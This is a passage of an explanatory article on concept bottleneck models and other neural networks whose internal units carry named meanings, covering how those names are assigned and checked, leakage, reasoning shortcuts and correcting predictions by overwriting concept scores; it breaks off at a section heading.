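# Debugging and Transferring Neural Networks Through Internal Units with Known Meanings

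## How a network can have units with known meanings

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the species of a bird, through a long series of simple calculations. In most networks, nobody knows what the numbers in the middle of the series stand for, so the usual way to fix a mistake is to train the whole network on more examples. In some networks, however, people have given particular numbers a meaning. For example, one number should be high when the bird has webbed feet, and another when there is water behind it. If the numbers match their meanings, a person can look for the one that is wrong and change it, or change how much it affects the answer, and leave the rest of the network alone. Research on this idea has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on its main architecture, the concept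 bottleneck model, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

The numbers in the middle are the outputs of the network's units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A fixed weighted sum of a layer's outputs (usually called a score along a "direction") also counts as a unit here, since it too is one number for each input to the network.

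The weights start out random. Training runs an example through the network, measures the gap between its answer and the correct one with a formula called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink that gap. End-to-end training adjusts all the layers at once, and the loss scores only the final answer. Nothing in the procedure requires a unit in a middle layer to stand for webbed feet, or for anything else a person could name.

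### Why ordinary units seldom match one concept

Most networks don't have units with known meanings. A network can store a concept as a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. This is called distributed representation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A single unit can therefore respond to an odd mix of things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Another responds to airplanes and airports, which could be two concepts or just one, aviation. There may be no right answer, because whether a unit has a single meaning depends on the inputs one tries and on how finely one distinguishes concepts, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points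 out.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests why a network might mix donuts with carrots: when it has more features to store than units, it may do better by having features share units. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference stays low. Elhage and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

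An experiment in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows how little a network's final answer depends on whether its units have known meanings. It took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise places, and replaced the units' outputs with random mixtures of one another, which amounts to a rotation here. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Yet the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can give the same answers as before, and a loss that depends only on the answer would be the same for both versions. The original units matched far more concepts than the random mixtures did, so ordinary training does line some units up with concepts, but it doesn't guarantee which ones.

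### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the meanings into the training target. Their recipe is to resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has exactly $k$ units, one for each of $k$ named concepts, and to penalise each unit for departing from its concept. The network then works in two stages:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; c = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; y = f(c)$$

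Here $x$ is the input, $c$ the list of $k$ concept scores and $y$ the answer. The part $g$ is the encoder, typically a large image network. The part $f$ is the label head, often one linear layer. For an example whose correct concepts are $c^*$ and whose correct answer is $y^*$, the full loss is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y^*\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j^*\big)$$

The first term is the label loss, which ordinary training also uses. The second is the concept loss, weighted by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer.

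Joint training, as Koh and colleagues call it, minimises the two terms together. Sequential training trains the encoder on the concept loss alone, then fits the head to the encoder's scores. Independent training trains the encoder the same way but fits the head to the true concept labels. On CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network had a species error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model, 24.0% for the independent one and 24.3% for the sequential one. Joint training does better than the other two methods because it can adjust the concept scores slightly to help predict the species. This also allows leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

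The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did roughly as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. But each of those images needed a radiologist's concept labels as well as a grade, so the method reduces the number of images needed more than it reduces expert time.

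The bottleneck matters as much as the concept loss. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side output and computed the answer from the image without using the concept scores. It had the lowest species error of all, 16.2%, but overwriting a concept score in it does not change the answer. With a strict bottleneck, the network computes the answer only from the concept scores, so the concepts must contain everything that the answer requires, a property called completeness. Some later designs add a residual channel, a second route around the named units, and so give up some of the control.

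### Where the names come from

In Koh and colleagues' model, people supply the names before training by labeling every training image. These labels were rough. CUB came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, and a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, had judged each one for each image. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that each new concept requires new manual annotation.

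It takes less work to start with a trained network and look for a direction that matches the concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with 50 pairs of images per concept, one image in each pair with the concept and one without. They fit a linear boundary between the two sets inside the network's last layers and use the vector perpendicular to it as the concept's direction. A new image's concept score is how far it lies along that direction. The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the training data again. They report that on CUB, the original kind of concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar performance.

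Text can replace the example images. CLIP places images and text in one shared space, so the word "stripes" gives a direction in that space, and an image scores high on stripes if it lies close to that direction. A language model can supply the list of words. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) prompts GPT-4 to "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}". It then drops any concept that is longer than 30 characters, too close to the name of a class, or rarely active in the images.

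Text can give a better set of units than labelled images do. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a task with 100 kinds of object, the original network was right 70.1% of the time. A bottleneck built from 170 labelled concepts was right 52.0% of the time, and one built from 527 text concepts was right 60.0% of the time, though the larger number of concepts presumably helped. The same researchers warn that CLIP is unreliable on specialist ideas such as the "blue whitish veil" of some skin lesions. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) recommends using human labels for medical data where available.

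Unlike the previous two methods, inspection after training starts with a unit and then looks for a name. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), crowdworkers looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly and described what they had in common. Bau and colleagues automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts pixel by pixel, then named each unit after the concept whose outlines best overlapped the areas where the unit was most active. Human raters accepted 71% of the names in the last layer tested, compared with 91% of names written by people. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a similar procedure on a layer of 512 units found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, though the network had been trained only to classify scenes.

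Inspection requires no change to training, but it can find only units that happen to match a concept. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts in the reference images match any unit. A match also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. A more recent variant trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activity into a large set of features, which people or programs then name.

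### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Named units are attractive mainly because ordinary networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to measure one such shortcut, the background of a photograph. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

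A program that classified birds by the scenery alone would be right on about 95% of the training images but wrong about every waterbird on land. To expose this, Sagawa and colleagues split the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and reported the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The scenery program has a worst-group accuracy of zero. ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group when trained in the usual way. The average stays so high partly because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where mismatched birds and backgrounds are rare. Waterbirds remains a common test, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a version with corrected labels.

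A small model makes the problem concrete. Its numbers are invented. Suppose an encoder gives each photograph four concept scores between 0 and 1, and a linear label head combines them:

waterbird score = 1.0 × webbed feet + 1.0 × seabird beak − 1.5 × tree-clinging body + 2.5 × water background − 1.5

A positive score means the bird is classified as a waterbird. The weight of 2.5 on the background is the shortcut. Bird A is a waterbird on land, and bird B is a landbird on water.

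| | Webbed feet | Seabird beak | Tree-clinging body | Water background | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.325 | landbird (wrong) |
| Bird B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.175 | waterbird (wrong) |

The sum for bird A is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.15 + 0.125 − 1.5 = −0.325, and the sum for bird B is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 + 2.375 − 1.5 = 0.175. Swapping the two background scores changes the sums to 1.925 and −2.075, which makes both answers correct. Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes describe only the bird, but the invented model also has a unit for the background, so a person can see the shortcut and intervene.

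### Three kinds of change

Someone who looks at bird A's photograph might decide that the beak belongs to a seabird and that 0.4 is too low. In a case correction, which the literature calls a test-time intervention, they overwrite that score for that one image and run the label head again. This needs no training data and almost no computation, but a person has to correct each image, and the correction doesn't carry over to other images. It also depends on the unit matching its name. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of concepts that were present in each image, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. From a control that scrambled which concept went with which unit, the authors conclude that the gain relied on the names fitting the units.

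A global edit changes the weight attached to a concept, such as the weight of 2.5 on water background, and so applies to every photograph the model processes afterward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed such edits because correcting individual cases leaves the faulty rule in place. A global edit could save a lot of work because it requires neither retraining nor data from the place where the model will be used, but somebody has to know which concept is causing the errors and roughly how much weight it should have.

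Partial retraining fits some of a network's weights again and holds the rest fixed. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the label head has only 112 × 200 = 22,400 concept weights, while the encoder has millions. If the encoder is fixed, the concept scores can be computed once and reused. Which part to retrain depends on the fault. Knab and colleagues distinguish wrong concept scores, which call for work on the encoder, from correct scores that the head combines badly. Partial retraining can also be used on networks built without a bottleneck. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) take an ordinary trained network, find its concepts with a small labelled validation set, and retrain only the layers after the point where they read the concepts. The large original training set needs no concept labels, and the earlier layers are unchanged, so they can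 still be used for other tasks.

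## Checking that a unit means what its name says

Every repair through a named unit assumes that the name is right. Someone who wants to remove the shortcut from the invented waterbird model would lower the weight on "water background", which helps only if that unit responds to water. It might respond to waterbirds instead. Because bird and background match in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, a unit that detected only the bird would match the true background in almost all of them, but in only half of the balanced test set. Lowering its weight would remove good evidence about the bird and leave the shortcut in place.

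A unit can also respond to the concept it is named after without affecting the network's answer, or carry other information alongside that concept, and these faults need different tests.

### Measuring overlap

Network dissection, Bau and colleagues' naming procedure, rests on an overlap score. In the version in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a unit $u$ gives a number $a_u(x,p)$ for each position $p$ in an image $x$. The threshold $t_u$ is the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions across all images. A second network, trained to outline objects, parts, materials and colours, supplies $s_c(x,p)$, which is 1 wherever concept $c$ appears and 0 elsewhere. The score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union:

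$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \text{ and } a_u(x,p)>t_u\,\big]}{P\big[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \text{ or } a_u(x,p)>t_u\,\big]}$$

Each unit takes the name of the best-scoring concept out of 1,825, and the match counts if the score is at least 4%.

A score of 4% is a low bar. If a concept covers 1% of all positions, the same share as the unit's active region, the unit reaches 4% when just 7.7% of its active region lies on the concept. That is almost eight times the overlap expected by chance, but more than nine-tenths of the active region is elsewhere. The fixed threshold also limits the score for large things, because the active region can cover only a small part of them. If sky fills 20% of all positions, a unit that is active only on sky can score at most 1/20, or 5%. A score of 5% can therefore come from a very good sky unit or from a poor unit for something small. Ten units that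 Bau and colleagues use to illustrate the method, with names such as "dog" and "train", score between 9% and 29%.

Testing a unit on other images helps check its name. One unit in the scene classifier matched airplanes with an overlap score of 9.0%, although the network had never received airplane labels. The researchers then used the unit's peak activity to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a dataset the network had not trained on. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result supports the name better than the overlap score does, though the unit still makes plenty of mistakes.

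### Whether the network uses the unit

Overlap describes when a unit is active, but not what the rest of the network does with its output. The next layer may give the unit a weight close to zero, or several units may carry the same signal. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear label head, researchers can read the weight directly. In an ordinary network, more layers follow, so researchers set the unit's output to zero and measure how the network's answers change.

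*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tested how removing units affects a network's accuracy on each of 365 scene classes, without retraining the network. For ski resorts, the researchers removed each of the 512 units in one layer in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on held-out images.

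| Units switched off | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last column. Removing only the top four units, which dissection had named after snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Across scene classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Units that mattered to many classes also tended to match concepts better than units that mattered to one or none.

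The last column of the table shows that an average can hide a unit's importance. Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly found that how selective a unit is for particular classes predicts its importance to individual classes well but its effect on overall accuracy poorly. Someone planning a repair should therefore measure the effect on the class or group they want to fix.

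Switching a unit off is a limited test of whether its name is accurate, because it removes all the information the unit carries. If a "snow" unit also responds to white skies, switching it off would lower accuracy whether the network relied on it to detect snow or white skies. A small drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because another unit may supply the same information.

Networks that generate images allow a more direct test, since a person can look at what changes in the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators that turn random numbers into pictures of scenes. They point out that a unit whose activity lines up with trees in the picture may not be what produces the trees. So they took a set of units $U$ and made two versions of each picture, $x_i$ with the units forced on and $x_a$ with the units forced to zero, and measured how much more of the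 concept appeared in the first:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_a)\big]$$

They call this the average causal effect. Objects usually depend on several units together, and trying every combination would take too long. So they gave each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the degrees at once to find a small set of units with a large effect.

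In the later paper, removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in the parts the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units produced a door where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky. Even units that clearly cause doors do so only in suitable surroundings, because later layers combine their output with everything around it. An edit that works on a handful of test images may therefore do nothing on others.

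### How leakage arises

In a strict concept bottleneck model, the answer depends only on the concept scores, so there is less doubt about whether the network uses them. But a unit that predicts a concept well may still encode much more than that concept, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For example, "has fur" is either true or false, but its score can be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information.

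Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the mechanism with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts don't distinguish them. But an encoder that has recognised a cat can make the fur score slightly higher than the tail score, and do the reverse for a dog, so the label head can classify the animal just by comparing the two scores.

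One concept is enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose that fur is present in every image of classes A and B, so its correct value is always 1. The encoder gives 0.62 for class A and 0.58 for class B, and the label head computes

$$100 \times (c - 0.60)$$

with a positive result meaning class A. Class A gets +2 and class B gets −2, so every answer is right, from a concept that contains no information about the class.

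Joint training can lead to this because it barely raises the concept loss. Suppose both classes had a score of 0.60. With the usual logarithmic losses, the concept loss would be 0.5108 per image, and the label loss would be 0.693, the value for a coin toss. Moving the scores apart to 0.62 and 0.58 raises the average concept loss to 0.5114 and cuts the label loss to 0.127. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss would have to be about 1,000 for this change to raise the total loss. The same thing can happen when the scores are closer to the true value, since a head with a larger weight can separate 0.99 from 0.98.

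Now a person looks at the images, sees that all the animals have fur, and corrects both scores to 1. The head computes 100 × (1 − 0.60) = +40 for every input and so always predicts class A. If the classes are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction was right. The corrections removed the small difference that the head depended on and moved the score far outside the range where the head learned its rule.

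Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the head would have exposed the problem, because 0.62 and 0.58 both become 1. A hard concept bottleneck model passes on only yes-or-no values, while a soft one passes on the full scores.

### What experiments on leakage found

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck at a time. If a unit held only its concept, the model should predict the arthritis grade no better than the true value of that concept does. For the tenth concept, the true value gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.80 in the grade. A jointly trained model with that single unit had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts, so the one unit carried nearly as much information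 about the grade as all ten together. The independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75, much closer to that of the true concept.

The same researchers drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. On the bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers warn that existing saliency methods may be a poor fit for concept units, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves. But the labels give a reason to believe the maps. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder can get leg colour right by recognising the species, without using the legs. This also happens with independent training, where the encoder never receives the species label.

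Leakage can occur even when the encoder and the head are trained separately, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and a head given the true values could only guess. They trained the encoder without the odd-or-even labels, then froze it and trained the head on its soft scores. This head was right 69% of the time.

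Nothing in the encoder's training rewarded it for passing extra information to the head here. Its score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. A nine, for example, may get a slightly higher score than a zero. The head learns to use whatever part of this variation helps its predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries, and the leakage grew as they added more of them.

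The problem gets worse when the model has no unit for a concept that the answer depends on. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. A jointly trained model with units for only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875. The jointly trained model did better because its two units also carried information about the third concept, which each predicted with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve this. In repeated runs, the spare unit did not reliably correspond to that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

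*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also links leakage to concepts that lack some of the information about the answer. But Havasi and colleagues still found leakage on two datasets whose concepts were sufficient by their measure. On the bird photographs, a joint model with a low weight on the concept loss named the right species 82.1% of the time but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of images. Getting all 112 right is a strict test, because a model that got each concept right 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass it for only about one image in a thousand. But a hard model got all of them right for 68.0% of images and still named the right species 79.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard model improved and the soft joint models got worse.

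They attribute the remaining gap in species accuracy partly to predicting concepts separately. Fur and scales never occur together, but a model that predicts each one independently can't represent that. They therefore predicted the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. This raised the share of images with all concepts right to 81.4% and species accuracy to 81.7%, without passing soft scores to the head.

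*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that all leakage is undesirable. If a model only has to predict, the extra accuracy from leakage may well be worth having. Leakage is harder to defend in a model that someone plans to repair by overwriting scores, because they can't tell what other information they will overwrite.

### Right answers from swapped concepts

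Even without leakage, a model can give good answers when each unit has a clean meaning that doesn't match its name. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and have studied it on digit addition, where a network is given images of digits and must output their sum.

Suppose the encoder turns each of two images into a digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed head adds the two digits. The training labels give the sum but not the digits, and every training pair contains one even digit and one odd digit. The encoder could then swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. This adds one to the even digit and subtracts one from the odd digit, so the sum never changes. For example, a 2 and a 5 become a 3 and a 4, which still add up to 7.

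The training loss is the same for this encoder as for a correct one, but the model fails when both digits are even. For example, it computes 2 + 4 as 3 + 5 = 8. Correcting one digit can also make a right answer wrong. Given a 2 and a 5, the model reads them as 3 and 4 and gets the correct sum, 7. If a person notices the misread 2 and fixes only that, the model computes 2 + 4 = 6.

A few concept labels help with this problem. If every even–odd pair occurs in training, the full swap is the only wrong reading of the digits that gets every sum right. Labelling the 2s is then enough to rule it out, because once the model has to read a 2 as 2, the sums determine the correct value of every odd digit, and the odd digits determine the other even ones. Rounding would not reveal the problem, since the values are already whole digits, and neither would switching off the units, since the model does use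 them.

### Names assigned by machines

Many recent models take their concept labels from vision-language models such as CLIP, and errors in those labels can also make a unit's name misleading. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues tested several such models and found that machine labels can differ considerably from those of experts, depending on the task. Concept accuracy was also not strongly correlated with the other measures of concept quality, so high accuracy is not enough to trust the units.

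*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports unusually detailed checks of its labels. OWLv2, a program that finds objects from text descriptions, searched each training image only for concepts on a list written for the image's true class. In the main version of the model, every concept outside that list counted as absent. People checked 453 concept-image pairs. They agreed with 90.7% of the concepts OWLv2 marked as present. But in a sample of strongly active concepts outside the list, they judged 72.9% to be present, so training had been pushing down scores that should have been high.

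OWLv2 was much worse at actions and relations. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that named the same objects, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee and a dog resting beside one, but only the first phrase was true of the image. OWLv2 gave the true phrase the higher score in 53.8% of 236 pairs, barely better than guessing, and accepted 97.0% of the false phrases. A unit trained on OWLv2's labels and named "dog catching a frisbee" would probably mean "dog and frisbee". GPT-4o accepted only 19.5% of the false phrases, but it had helped write them, which may have made the test easier for it.

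The paper also checks whether the finished units match their names. For each of 60 bird concepts, GPT-4o looked at the images that activated the unit most and at a random group, without knowing which was which. It judged that the concept matched 66.7% of the most activating images and 30.8% of the random ones, and it picked out the right group for 76.7% of the concepts. Most names therefore have some connection with their units. But GPT-4o failed to pick out the right group for almost a quarter of the concepts, and its own judgments are sometimes wrong.

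Measuring the whole model's accuracy would not have revealed any of this. According to earlier work cited in the paper, a linear head can nearly match the original network's answers when the concept layer is large enough, even if that layer's weights are random and its units' names mean nothing.

### Shuffling the names

A more demanding test, called the permutation control, repeats an edit with the names shuffled. The same paper first raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each test image, then repeated the edit with five different shuffles. Each shuffled version changed the same number of units per image and kept the overall frequency of each concept, but a label such as "striped tail" now pointed to an unrelated unit.

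| | No edit | Names in place | Names shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB birds | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The control rules out the possibility that raising any equally large set of units would help. On CUB, edits with the wrong names did serious damage.

The names themselves may not have produced the whole gain. The training labels came from lists written for each image's true class. If the test labels did too, knowing which units to raise reveals a lot about the answer. Such a clue could matter a lot, because in the same paper, deleting every unit outside the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46% with no information about which concepts were visible. Shuffling the names removes both the clue about the class and the names' meaning, so it can't separate their effects. A control that shuffled names only within each class's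 list would come closer.

### Checks to run before an edit

Another check, on the model as a whole, is to train the label head on soft scores and again on rounded ones, then compare accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial datasets in which the concepts had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, so the difference had to be leakage. On real data, a difference is harder to interpret, because a score of 0.6 may also reflect real uncertainty about a blurred image, which is useful to the head.

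The other check is Havasi and colleagues' completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The score compares what the concepts reveal about the answer with what the concepts and the raw input reveal together. A value of 1 means that the input adds nothing. A low value is a warning that important concepts are missing, and that the named units are likely to have taken over their work. Estimating it requires training a model with a residual channel.

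The remaining checks apply to individual units. None of them is enough alone.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Compare the unit's scores with human labels on images where the concept and the answer come apart | Extra information carried in the exact value of the score |
| Measure overlap with outlined regions | Whether the network uses the unit, and any concept nobody outlined |
| Switch the unit off, and on where possible | Duplicate units, and which part of the unit's signal mattered |
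| Try to predict other concepts from the unit's score | Concepts without labels; concepts that naturally occur together also look like a fault |
| Overwrite the score with its true value on held-out images and count answers gained and lost | Damage in groups that are rare in those images |
| Repeat the edit with the names shuffled | Gains that come from knowing the class |

For the invented waterbird model, the first check is the most urgent. The standard training set has too few waterbirds on land to do this check well, so someone would have to collect more mismatched images, or set some aside, before changing the weight on "water background". They would also need to repeat the checks after any fine-tuning, which can change what a unit responds to without changing its name.

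## Correcting one prediction by correcting its concepts

In a case correction, a person reads the concept scores for one input, picks a score to check, overwrites it if it is wrong, and reruns only the label head.

The invented waterbird model got bird A wrong, with a total of −0.325. Someone who sees a seabird's beak in the photograph corrects the beak score from 0.4 to 1. With a linear head, the total changes by the concept's weight times the change in its score, here 1.0 × 0.6, so it rises to 0.275 and the answer changes to waterbird. Some other accurate corrections would not have fixed the answer. Raising webbed feet from 0.8 to 1 alone gives −0.125, which is still too low. Lowering water background from 0.05 to 0 alone is accurate because the bird is on land, but it reduces the total to −0.45 because that concept has a positive weight.

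In some classifiers, the head receives raw scores with no fixed maximum, so a person can't enter 1 to mark a concept as present. For these models, Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent.

### Corrections on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with a program that looked up the true concept labels. On the knee X-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order they had worked out on held-out images. Arthritis was graded on a scale from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from just over 0.4 to about 0.3.

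On the bird photographs, they corrected related attributes together, so that one question about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. They skipped attributes that were not visible and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many questions were irrelevant to the bird shown.

Corrections helped independently trained models most. Their heads learn from true concept values, which is what a correction supplies. The sequential and joint heads learn from predicted scores, so true values differ more from their training inputs. On the X-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models without corrections, but better once all ten concepts had their true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with a very low weight on the concept loss. Its units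 matched their concepts poorly, and leakage is a likely cause of the increase.

Some of the difference on birds may come from the percentile values. Koh and colleagues trained another joint model whose head received probabilities between 0 and 1, so they could enter the true values directly. Corrections helped this model more, but without them its error was 22.4%, against 19.9% for the usual joint model. They also found that corrections on the X-rays helped less when the head was linear, but could not explain why.

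These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the birds, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird had the standard attributes of its species. The results suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but testing that would require a study with people.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing which concept to correct. The simplest rule picks the concept the encoder is least certain about, the one with a score closest to 0.5. Halving the species error on the bird photographs took 12 corrections with this rule and 43 with random choice.

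Uncertainty alone doesn't take account of how much the answer depends on a concept. Another of their rules sets each concept to 0 and then to 1, runs the head both times, and measures how far the prediction moves. It averages the two results using the encoder's own probabilities:

$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the concept score, $\hat y$ is the current prediction, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For bird A, with totals converted to probabilities by the logistic function, the rule gives these values:

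| | Score | Total if set to 0 | Total if set to 1 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.8 | −1.125 | −0.125 | 0.017 |
| Seabird beak | 0.4 | −0.725 | 0.275 | 0.029 |
| Tree-clinging body | 0.1 | −0.175 | −1.675 | 0.018 |
| Water background | 0.05 | −0.45 | 2.05 | 0.026 |

Both rules rank the beak first. The background ranks last by uncertainty but second by expected change, because its weight is large enough to reverse the answer if the encoder is wrong about it.

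No rule was best everywhere. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, expected change did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller than the gap on birds. A rule that picked the concept expected to make the answer most certain did worse than random choice in models trained sequentially or jointly. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images received more, also helped.

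Some questions cost more to answer than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each concept as

$$\alpha \times \text{uncertainty} + \beta \times \text{effect on the answer} - \gamma \times \text{cost}$$

and tune the three weights on held-out data. For chest X-rays, they consulted specialists and set the cost at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how difficult the concept was to label. A non-expert can recognise a fracture, for example, while some other findings need a radiologist. Their method did better than a fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper's abstract gives 5–10% after five questions over competitive baselines, while its results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order.

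The answers in these tests were also simulated. Uncertainty often comes from something the photograph doesn't show. In one example, the question was about the wing shape of a bird with closed wings. The program could answer because it had the standard labels for the species, but a person with only the photograph might not be able to.

### True values that make the answer worse

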